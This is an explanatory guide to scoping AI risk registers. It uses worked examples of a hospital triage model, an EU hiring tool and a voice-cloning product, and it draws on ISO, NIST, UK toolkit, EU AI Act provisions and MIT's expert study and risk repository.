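# Setting the scope of an AI risk register

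## What an AI risk register is and what its scope decides

A risk register is a maintained record of the risks that someone has identified in a project, product or organisation, usually with a rating, an owner and a response for each. Many are spreadsheets. An AI risk register records the risks of AI systems. A company may keep one for a single chatbot, and a government may keep one that covers every AI system in the country. A register's scope is the set of rules about which risks to include, which people choose before they write the first entry. Two registers for the same system can look completely different, and much of the difference comes from their scope.

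Harm is damage or loss to people, property, institutions, the environment or anything else the register recognises as able to suffer it. Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two. A risk source is anything that can give rise to harm, such as a model capability, a design fault or a competitive pressure. Safety engineers often use the term "hazard" instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats hazards as only those risk sources with an inherently harmful property, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources, such as poor data or confusion about who has the authority to decide, have no such property.

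The US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in its 2024 profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse. This matters most where an AI system replaces fallible people. A nurse working without the system also misses sick patients, so a hospital has to say whether it is counting every patient the system misses or only the increase over what nurses miss.

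### One entry, field by field

Suppose an emergency department uses a language model to summarise each arriving patient's notes and suggest how urgently the patient needs a doctor. NIST describes a similar case, in which a false summary of patient records could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. It classes this risk as confabulation, the confident production of false content.

The entry below uses an invented hospital and invented figures. Its scales come from the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), in which a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

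| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system leaves a warning sign out of its summary and ranks a patient with early sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) as non-urgent; treatment comes too late |
| Risk source | A model that can omit or invent details; staff who trust its ranking too readily |
| Risk bearer | Adult patients in the emergency department |
| Existing control | A triage nurse checks every ranking |
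| Likelihood | 3 of 5: 20% to 50% chance of at least one case in twelve months |
| Severity | 4 of 5: death or permanent injury of one patient |
| Score | 12 of 25 |
| Response | Add an alarm that overrides the ranking when vital signs are abnormal |
| Expected score after response | 8 of 25 (likelihood 2, severity 4) |
| Risk owner | Clinical director of emergency medicine |
| Scope and assumptions | One site, adults only, current model version, normal staffing |
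| How found | Workshop with nurses; review of 200 past summaries |
| Version and review | Version 3; review every quarter and at each model update |

The likelihood score takes the most work. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the exposure is 60 patients a year who arrive with early sepsis. The system ranks 2% of them as non-urgent, which makes 1.2 hazardous events a year. Staff catch three in four of these errors before the delay causes harm, which leaves 0.3 serious injuries a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, which falls in the band for a score of 3. An alarm that halves the remaining errors lowers the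 chance to about 14%, a score of 2.

The UK government attaches no period to its probability bands, so a team has to choose one. Over five years, the same department should expect 1.5 serious injuries, which makes the chance of at least one about 78%. This raises the score from 12 to 16, although the system hasn't changed.

A single severity rating can also cover several risks. The Johner Institute, writing about medical devices, observes that one fault usually sets off a chain of harms, each with a different probability and so each a different risk, and that most manufacturers do not examine the chain in such detail. For the septic patient, the chain might run from worsening infection to organ damage to death. The entry above combines death and permanent injury, which a stricter register would list separately.

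The last three rows follow a recommendation from Ziosi and colleagues that a register document the scope and assumptions behind its entries, how risks were identified, and what changed between versions, so that others can trace and audit it. These rows are of little use to the nurse on duty, but without them nobody can tell later whether the hospital judged the system safe for children or never checked.

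### Registers, taxonomies and incident databases

People often use "risk register" loosely for any long list of AI dangers, including taxonomies and incident databases, which serve different purposes. A taxonomy, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository or the twelve headings in NIST's profile, classifies risks. In NIST's scheme, the triage fault would fall under "confabulation" with the false outputs of all other generative systems, and there would be no rating for this hospital or name of anyone who has to fix it. An incident database records what has already happened, so the fault would appear there only after it had caused an incident and somebody had reported it.

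A taxonomy helps a person filling in a register avoid blind spots, and past incidents suggest events that might recur. But each can mislead if a drafter copies it wholesale. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that taxonomies may give a false sense of completeness where empirical data are missing. They also note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the events in them may be the ones that drew the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

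A register is distinctive because somebody keeps it in order to act on the risks it lists. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) tells organisations to identify risk owners, the individuals with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. The UK government lets teams use an existing register in place of its own workbook, provided they can observe and update risks, mitigations and owners in it. Even having an owner does not guarantee action. Toyota's register listed the damage that faults in the Prius could do to the company's reputation, but the company still failed to act.

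### Two definitions of risk

Most registers use one of two definitions of risk, often without the people who write them noticing which. The first comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and ISO's *Risk management* (2022), the companion vocabulary, is explicitly about risks faced by organisations. The UK toolkit similarly defines a risk as a potential future event that affects "your objectives".

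The second definition, from Guide 51, is that risk is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It doesn't refer to anyone's objectives. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical device makers, uses the same wording.

Applied to the triage system, the two definitions give different lists.

| What could happen | Under ISO 31000 | Under Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A septic patient waits too long and dies | Goes in if patient safety is among the hospital's objectives, or else as a claim for damages | Goes in |
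| The supplier doubles its licence fee | Goes in | Stays out |
| Patients' records leak | Goes in, as a fine and a loss of trust | Goes in only if the leak damages someone's health or property |
| Faster triage frees nurses for other work | Goes in, as an opportunity | Stays out |

The responses differ too. ISO counts contracts and insurance among the ways to treat a risk. Insurance that pays the hospital's legal costs reduces the effect of a lawsuit on its finances, but it doesn't make the patient any less likely to die. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer and risk acceptance out of their account of mitigation because neither reduces harm.

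Under ISO 31000, the hospital can close most of the gap by writing down "no patient comes to serious harm through triage" as an objective, and it probably would. But the protection then depends on somebody choosing to write that objective, and a company whose product mostly affects strangers has less reason to do so.

Guide 51 also has a gap. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as aimed at harm to people, society and infrastructure, but its own definition of harm covers only people's health, property and the environment. A system that wrongly turned thousands of people down for jobs would not count as harmful under that definition unless their health suffered. For a register meant to protect people outside the organisation, Guide 51's wording is still the better starting point, with a longer list of harms and of who or what can suffer them. Ziosi and colleagues similarly take the sequence of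 steps from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority for the content.

ISO/IEC confirmed Guide 51 in July 2025, so its definition stands. The ISO 31000 wording may still change in the third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, a draft of which was open for comment until March 2026.

### Scope comes before the list

In the ISO 31000 process, an organisation sets its scope, context and criteria before it identifies risks. The scope covers the decisions that people need to make, the time and location, and any specific inclusions and exclusions. Context means the organisation's internal and external circumstances, and criteria are the rules for judging how much risk it will take. The order matters because a team that lists risks first can then set the scope to exclude any it would rather not deal with.

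An organisation has to decide the register's purpose before setting its boundary, because each later choice has to be judged against that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some organisations emphasise regulatory compliance while others put social or economic goals first, and that each objective can imply different priorities, trade-offs and criteria.

If the hospital keeps its register for compliance, the law has already settled part of the scope. The *AI and data protection risk toolkit* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, covers risks to individuals' rights and freedoms, so leaked records are central to it and the licence fee is irrelevant. A manufacturer deciding whether to release the product needs entries that bear on that decision, including what Guide 51 calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a tired nurse accepting every ranking without reading it.

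If most emergency departments in a country buy the same model, they may all miss the same kind of patient in the same week. NIST calls this pattern algorithmic monoculture. A health ministry planning for the whole country would worry about this risk, though no single hospital would record it. Researchers may want to include speculative risks that have no owner or rating, but their register then starts to become a taxonomy.

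One document can serve two of these purposes, but only if its keeper can tell which entries serve which purpose. The UK government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and to share it with two central teams, who will use the logs to decide where to invest in further work. Those teams would find it hard to combine logs that were kept for different, unstated purposes.

A team that sets the register's purpose first may still need to revise it later. ISO says the risk management process is iterative in practice, even though it is presented as a sequence. Ziosi and colleagues think the most capable AI systems make this worse, because the systems keep changing and what a team finds while identifying risks can upset its original objectives. It therefore seems sensible for a team to write the purpose down early and change it openly.

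Drafters do not have to invent a vocabulary for any of this. NIST already describes generative AI risks along four dimensions:

- Lifecycle stage: design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning.
- Scope, by which NIST means the level at which a risk exists: a single model or system, a particular application, or the wider ecosystem, such as labour markets.
- Source: the design, training or operation of the model, its inputs or outputs, or human behaviour, including misuse and people's interaction with the system.
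- Time scale: abrupt or drawn out, from the immediate distress that a deepfake image causes to the slow effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions.

The triage fault arises in operation, at the level of one application, from a model output and a person's reliance on it, and it causes harm within hours. These four dimensions describe the fault well, but they don't determine whether it belongs in a given register, because a drafter could place every proposed AI risk somewhere on them.

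NIST limited the profile to risks that had an empirical evidence base in July 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile does not apply this distinction strictly. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is largely about what generative AI may enable "in the future", and it cites studies which found that the language models of the time gave minimal help beyond a search engine. A rule tied to one month's evidence also goes out of date quickly in this field.

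A register's scope comes down to six decisions:

1. Whose harm counts, and who must act on it?
2. Which types of harm go in?
3. How severe must a harm be able to get before the risk earns an entry?
4. How many steps may separate the AI system from the harm?
5. Within what period must the event or its harm fall?
6. Which places does the register cover?

The effect of a harm threshold depends on how many hospitals the register covers. If a register includes only risks that could cause a hundred deaths or permanent injuries a year, the hospital's register leaves out the triage fault, because the expected number there is 0.3. If 400 hospitals run the same model with the same error rate, the expected number across the country is 120, so the fault belongs in the ministry's register under the same threshold.

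## Deciding whose harm counts and who must act

The hospital's triage entry lists the adult patients as risk bearers and the clinical director as risk owner. It doesn't record who causes the harm or who else could reduce it. A hospital can sometimes leave this out, because the director can change how the nurses use the system. This information matters more when several companies each supply part of a system and none controls all of it.

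### Four roles in one hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain in the EU screens job applicants with a tool from a software vendor, which built it on a third company's general-purpose language model. The tool scores each CV against the job advert, deducts points for gaps in work history, and ranks the applicants. Recruiters read only the CVs at the top of the list, so people who took time off for medical treatment get fewer interviews than equally qualified people who didn't.

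| Role | Meaning | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk bearer | Suffers the harm | Applicants with gaps in their work history because of illness or disability |
| Cause | Contributes to the harm, by doing something or failing to | The developer, whose model treats gaps as a bad sign; the vendor, which never tested for this; the chain, which set the cut-off |
| Control | Can make the harm less likely or less severe | The vendor, which can hide employment dates from the model; the chain, which can read more CVs; a regulator, which can require tests |
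| Risk owner | Answers for the entry | The chain's head of recruitment |

A drafter who doesn't separate who caused a harm from who can control it will probably name only the model developer. The developer may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring, and retraining a model is slow and expensive. The vendor could hide the dates much sooner. The chain could have a recruiter read every CV that the tool marks down for a gap, without waiting for either company.

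Merging control with ownership causes a different problem. ISO says a risk owner should have authority as well as accountability, but the head of recruitment has authority only over the cut-off, not the model, and the chain can't appoint one of the vendor's engineers as owner. It can record in the entry what it needs from the vendor, such as interview rates for different groups of applicants, and what the head of recruitment will do if the vendor doesn't supply it. She could, for example, switch off the ranking.

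A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to assign these roles. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, 2026, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). In mid-2026 the judge largely refused Workday's latest attempt to have the claims dismissed (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*).

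Two other rulings are more relevant to a register. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the agency theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and sits in accounts that Workday isn't free to open. So a vendor may be able to change the AI but not see whom it rejects, while each employer can see this but can't change the AI. The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate, and in March 2027 it will hear the applicants' request to run the case as a full class action.

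### Risks to the employer and risks to applicants

The supermarket chain probably already has a company-wide risk register, and the easiest option is to add the hiring tool to it. As under ISO 31000, that register covers risks to the organisation, so it would be misleading to present it as a record of what the tool could do to people.

| What could happen | Register of risks to the chain | Register of risks to society |
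|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant sues for discrimination | Goes in, as a legal cost | The discrimination goes in, whether or not anyone sues |
| Qualified applicants miss interviews and never learn why | Vanishes, because it costs the chain almost nothing | Goes in |
| Other large employers buy the same tool, and it rejects the same people everywhere | Vanishes | Goes in |
| People with gaps in their work history give up applying | Vanishes, or looks like a saving in recruiters' time | Goes in |
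| A newspaper reports that the tool is biased | Goes in, as damage to reputation | Stays out |
| The tool stops working for a day | Goes in | Stays out, unless applicants lose jobs over it |

Discrimination appears in both registers, but at very different sizes. Suppose 2,000 disabled people apply to the chain each year. The chain interviews 30% of its other applicants but only 21% of equally qualified disabled ones, so 180 disabled people a year miss an interview they would otherwise have had. If one interview in six leads to a job, 30 of them miss a job. If two of the 180 find out and sue, and each claim costs the chain €15,000, the company's register would show an expected loss of €30,000 a year, which is small for a large supermarket chain.

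The chain could reduce even that figure by making the bias harder to discover. If applicants didn't know that software had ranked them, perhaps nobody would sue, and the risk to the chain would fall almost to zero even though 180 people would still miss their interviews.

A register of risks to society can also omit this harm if it defines the bearer too broadly. The chain fills the same number of jobs whichever applicants it picks, so a drafter who looked only at total employment would find no loss. Listing disabled applicants as a separate bearer makes the harm visible.

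The law can make whoever harms others pay for it, so the two registers would give similar answers if every wronged applicant could discover the wrong, prove the case and recover the full loss. An applicant who has received only a two-line rejection email is unlikely to manage all of that. This reasoning also doesn't cover someone whom ten employers reject, when no single employer has caused most of the loss.

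The chain can keep both kinds of entry in one spreadsheet if it scores each row for the bearer named there. It should also expect some internal resistance. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, observes that many organisations still treat AI risk as a compliance matter or a distant concern.

### How experts divide vulnerability from responsibility

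*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to establish who is vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them. The 272 experts mentioned in Burnham's title took part in this Delphi study, answering the same questions anonymously over several rounds and seeing each other's answers in between. The core team came from MIT and the University of Queensland.

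To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The team recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The experts considered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, from discrimination to competition between developers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They scored each risk's severity over five years, how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to it, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it. The vulnerability and responsibility scales ran from 1 to 5, with a "don't know"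 option.

Before the second and third rounds, the team showed participants charts of everyone's scores along with the written reasons, and participants could then revise their own. One expert, on reading the others' comments about schools, moved a rating for risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable". The team counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of responses fell within one point of the median and a majority chose the median itself. (The paper sets that majority at more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.)

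These were the seven types of actor, with their counterparts in the hiring case:

| Actor | Definition in the study | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer (general-purpose) | Creates general-purpose foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks | The company that trained the language model |
| AI developer (specialised) | Creates AI systems for specific applications or industries | The software vendor |
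| AI deployer | Puts AI systems to use within an organisation, or in products and services for customers or the public | The supermarket chain |
| AI infrastructure provider | Provides computing power, cloud infrastructure or data to train and run AI | The vendor's cloud company; a firm that sold it old CVs for testing |
| AI governance actor | Creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI | A regulator or standards body |
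| AI user | Uses or relies on AI systems without modifying them significantly | A recruiter |
| Affected stakeholder | Is indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs | An applicant |

Users and affected stakeholders were rated the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Both kinds of developer typically scored 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to developers' exposure to liability, reputational damage and regulatory action. These are the same kinds of risk that fill a company's own register. Infrastructure providers scored 2 on most risks.

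The responsibility scores were nearly the reverse of the vulnerability scores. General-purpose developers and governance actors received medians of 4 or 5 on most risks, while affected stakeholders received 2 or 3. Drafters can look up the scores for a particular risk in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, which charts each actor's vulnerability beside its responsibility.

The same division exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are most at risk and engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent the harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that those industries connect the two groups through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden of the delay, but most of the benefit goes to other people. It is therefore risky to let the most responsible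 party decide alone whose harm counts.

The experts agreed much more at the extremes. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Of the experts who gave an employer, fewer than one in ten worked for a government or a frontier AI company, so most of the panel was assigning duties to other people. This is a reason to read the responsibility scores as informed opinion about who ought to act, though the experts may still be right.

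Some panelists disagreed with the majority. One expert argued that users should carry more responsibility than general-purpose developers, because a manufacturer held to account for every knife crime would make only blunt knives. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene. The disagreement depends largely on whether a developer can prevent the harm without ruining the product. The hiring case could support either side. A general-purpose model that refused to read CVs would also be less useful to applicants, but the vendor can hide employment dates with little disadvantage to anyone.

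### Taking the scores apart

Each of the two scores combines factors that a register needs to keep separate. The study defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity combined. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred.

The supermarket chain has high exposure, since all its hiring goes through the tool, but low sensitivity, because its recruiters could go back to reading CVs. An applicant might encounter the tool only once, but it could hurt her a great deal if she badly needs the job. Similarly, an expert on the panel said that a bank is highly vulnerable to a biased lending model, but the person who doesn't get the loan is extremely vulnerable and isn't even the AI's user. A way to apply without the tool reduces an applicant's exposure, whereas a quick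 second review of rejections reduces her sensitivity.

Responsibility had three parts. Obligation is how far an actor should take the lead on a risk, capability is whether it has the skills and resources to address it, and causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm. These correspond closely to owner, control and cause. But the experts gave a single score for all three, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the model developer and the supermarket chain both score 4, the developer's 4 might reflect its ability to retrain the model and the chain's might reflect its choice of cut-off. The remedy might be to ask for a fix in the first case and to change a setting in the second. A drafter can't recover that difference from the published scores, so copying them into an "owner" column would be a mistake.

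Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreement about vulnerability from disagreement about responsibility. The first is mostly about facts, and better evidence could settle it, while the second is mostly about values, such as how much weight to give to distant causes. The chain can therefore use interview rates to check whether disabled applicants are losing out, but data can't settle who should own the entry, so someone with authority has to decide.

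The list of actors also has problems. "Infrastructure provider" covers both companies that sell computing power and companies that supply data, and several experts objected that their responsibilities differ. If the vendor tuned its tool on CVs from an employer that rarely hired disabled people, the firm that sold those CVs helped to cause the bias, while the cloud company that rents out the servers may have had nothing to do with it. Even this split isn't clean. One panel member noted that cloud providers also decide which bias-detection tools to offer and at what price, and that many developers simply switch those tools on and trust them. A register should name the specific company and what it supplied.

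The more serious worry is that sharing responsibility at all can create what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a duty and none of them holds it. The vendor may assume that recruiters check the rankings, while the recruiters assume that the vendor tested them. There is still a good case for giving the developer, vendor, chain and regulator something to do, because several layers of protection can catch an error that one layer misses. The usual remedy is to divide the tasks but give the register entry one owner. The vendor tests the tool, the recruiters review the CVs with gaps, and the head of recruitment has to find out whether they have done so.

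This works inside the chain, but less well for a risk such as many employers rejecting the same people, which no company can own because none of them can see it. A government register could list a regulator as the owner of that risk, and the chain's register could record the transfer. If no regulator will take it, the entry should show "no owner", which is more useful than naming a manager who can do nothing about the problem.

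### Animals and AI systems as bearers

All seven types of actor are people or human institutions, so the study had no category for harm to animals or AI systems. Yet one of its 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be sentient and that people might mistreat them. The team told experts to score its severity using the scale for human and civil rights, "and adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which many found difficult. When rating responsibility, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main charts and cautioned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts risks to animals as well.

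The case for including animals is that they can suffer and AI systems already affect some of them. For example, a camera system that watches for lame cows on a dairy farm might miss a tenth of them. Under Guide 51's definition of harm, the register would record a lame cow as damaged property and rate the harm by the farmer's financial loss, so a cheap animal in severe pain would hardly count. If the register's purpose includes animal welfare, it has to list the cow as the bearer of the harm.

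AI systems are a harder case, because it isn't clear that there is anyone to harm. One argument for including them is that the possible harm is enormous, even if its probability is tiny. An expert on the panel thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but put the chance that the systems could suffer at about one in a million. If they could, people might cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has. If "many" means six, the expected harm equals that of all the factory farming in history. A second argument came from another panel member, who feared that treating advanced systems as mere tools, without considering whether they might be sentient, would normalise a moral catastrophe.

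The result of the multiplication is unreliable because both inputs are guesses. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion gets an answer a thousand times smaller, and no existing measurement shows which is right. A register compares risks to decide what to do first, and an entry like this could rank above every human harm on the list or drop off it entirely, depending on who filled it in.

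The opposite mistake, treating AI systems as conscious when they aren't, may be more likely to cause harm. One expert who has published on the subject considered conscious AI extremely unlikely with current methods, but expected people to treat systems as conscious anyway, trusting their advice, growing attached to them or letting them take the blame for decisions. Those harms fall on humans, so a register can record them in the ordinary way. They should be recorded separately from harm to the AI system, which is where the study's experts had difficulty.

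On balance, animals belong in a register whenever the system acts on them and somebody can observe the result. A company that trains large models can reasonably track possible harm to AI systems, preferably on a separate list without numerical scores, with someone responsible for watching the evidence. The supermarket chain can leave both out, but it should record the exclusion so that later readers know someone considered the question.

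### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role and treats hiring tools as high-risk. Its main roles are the provider, roughly the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. In the supermarket case, the vendor is the provider of the hiring tool and the chain is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires the provider to run a risk management process for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse and any it discovers once the system is on the market, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It has to consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable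 groups. These are all risks to people, so the provider can't meet the requirement with a list of threats to its own business.

But the third paragraph limits the whole article to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. The risk that the vendor's tool penalizes applicants for gaps in their work history is plainly within this limit. The risk that recruiters trust the ranking too much probably is too, since the vendor could change the display or explain how often the tool is wrong. But if the chain stops taking paper applications when it installs the tool, people without internet access can no longer apply, and nothing in the tool's design would help them. The vendor can leave that risk out, even though the chain could quickly fix it by accepting paper applications again.

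The limit makes sense for a legal duty. It would be unfair to punish a provider for something it had no means of changing, and a file full of such risks would distract from the ones it can fix. The limit works less well as the scope of a register, because it selects risks by what one company can control before anyone has decided whose harm counts. It leaves out risks that a deployer or a government could reduce. Read literally, it also leaves out any danger for which nobody knows a design fix, even though such a danger may be the best reason not to release the system.

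Deployers' own duties cover some of the gap. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the chain to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The chain must also monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

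None of this requires the chain to write a full list of risks to applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others as those who must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group. A city council that bought the same hiring tool would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary supermarket would not. The chain may still need a data protection impact assessment, but that could easily miss the people who can't apply online.

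A company that uses an AI system can also become its provider. Suppose the chain drops the vendor and instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 9. A 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and the chain could then be responsible for a model that it can neither inspect nor change. The article separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the chain would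 be wise to settle that agreement before it builds anything.

These duties are law, but they don't yet apply to hiring tools. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the wording of Articles 9 and 26 but postponed the date they take effect. The National Law Review confirms that the date for AI used in employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The amendments also let the European Commission limit Article 9 for some of those products where other EU safety law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products. A hospital whose triage system counts as a medical device should therefore recheck the provider's duties before relying on them in its register.

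Once the rules apply, the chain will have to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, an applicant who believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. More than two of the 180 applicants might then find out what happened to them. The chain's expected legal costs would rise, and its register would show a little more of the harm applicants were already suffering.

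## Choosing the types of harm

After deciding whose harm counts, the drafter chooses which types of harm to include. This choice depends partly on how the register sorts its entries, because people tend to look for risks under the headings they already have. A register can sort by harm (death, financial loss, lost privacy), by source (a capability, a fault, misuse) or by domain (a subject area such as misinformation or security).

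### Three ways to sort the same risks

Suppose a company sells a tool that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. Publishers use it to make audiobooks, and drug companies use it to read medicine leaflets aloud for blind patients.

| What could happen | By harm | By source | By domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster phones a man in his daughter's voice and takes his savings | Financial loss | Misuse of a capability | Malicious actors |
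| The tool reads "fifteen" as "fifty" and a patient takes an overdose | Death or injury | Fault | System failures |
| A thief steals the customers' voice recordings | Lost privacy | Weak security | Privacy and security |
| Studios stop hiring voice actors | Financial loss | A capability that works as intended | Socioeconomic harm |

Sorting by harm keeps attention on the victims and lets the company compare similar harms, such as money lost to fraud and money lost by actors. But it puts a single source of harm under several headings. For example, a thief who stole voice recordings could also use them to get past a bank's voice check, so weak security belongs under financial loss as well as lost privacy. An engineer who read only the privacy heading would underestimate the value of a security fix. A worrying capability also has no obvious place in the register if nobody has identified its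 victims yet.

Engineers usually prefer to sort harms by source, since each heading points to something they can fix. But this makes it easy to miss harms from a system that works properly. The voice actors lose work because the tool is good, so a list of faults would leave out their loss. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse caused partly by interactions between several trading algorithms that were each working as intended.

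Domains are the most familiar headings, and they often match the way an organisation divides its work, so the security team can take one heading and the legal team another. But the headings tend to mix causes with effects, so the same risk can appear twice, or be missed because two teams each think the other is handling it. The largest collection of AI risks has this problem too.

### How MIT assembled its AI Risk Repository

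The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the repository.

They started in April 2024 by searching a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks. Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and ranked the records by likely relevance. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones had stopped appearing. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Further recommendations up to December 2025 added 31 more, for a total of 74.

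Next, the team copied each document's risk categories and subcategories into a database, keeping the original wording where possible. This gave 1,725 entries but fewer distinct dangers, because two frameworks that both list discrimination contribute an entry each.

The team sorted the risks by starting with an existing classification and revising its headings wherever risks didn't fit, until the headings no longer needed changing. They did this twice, starting from a different classification each time, because some frameworks explained how risks arise while others described the resulting hazards and harms, and one set of headings couldn't cover both.

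The causal taxonomy has three parts, each with an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. The split was 38% human, 42% AI and 21% other.
- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Only 13% came before and 62% came after.

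The voice fraud would be classed as human, intentional and post-deployment, and the misread dose as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. These percentages describe what the frameworks cover, so the 13% doesn't mean that development is safe.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
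| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; a polluted information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
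| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The average source framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% of frameworks mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and 3% mentioned AI welfare. Some of this narrowness is deliberate, since 13 of the 74 documents dealt only with large language models. Still, a company that adopts one published framework as its list of headings will probably start with about a third of the subdomains.

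The repository's team left out frameworks about a single sector or a single kind of risk, so the hospital using it as a checklist for its triage system would also need a list written for medicine. Only one person coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way.

The contents also keep changing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, held about 770 risk categories, less than half of today's number. The numbering varies too. Fraud is subdomain 4.3 in the paper by Slattery and colleagues but 4.2 on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons. A register that borrows these headings should therefore cite them by name and record the version.

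### Where the headings overlap

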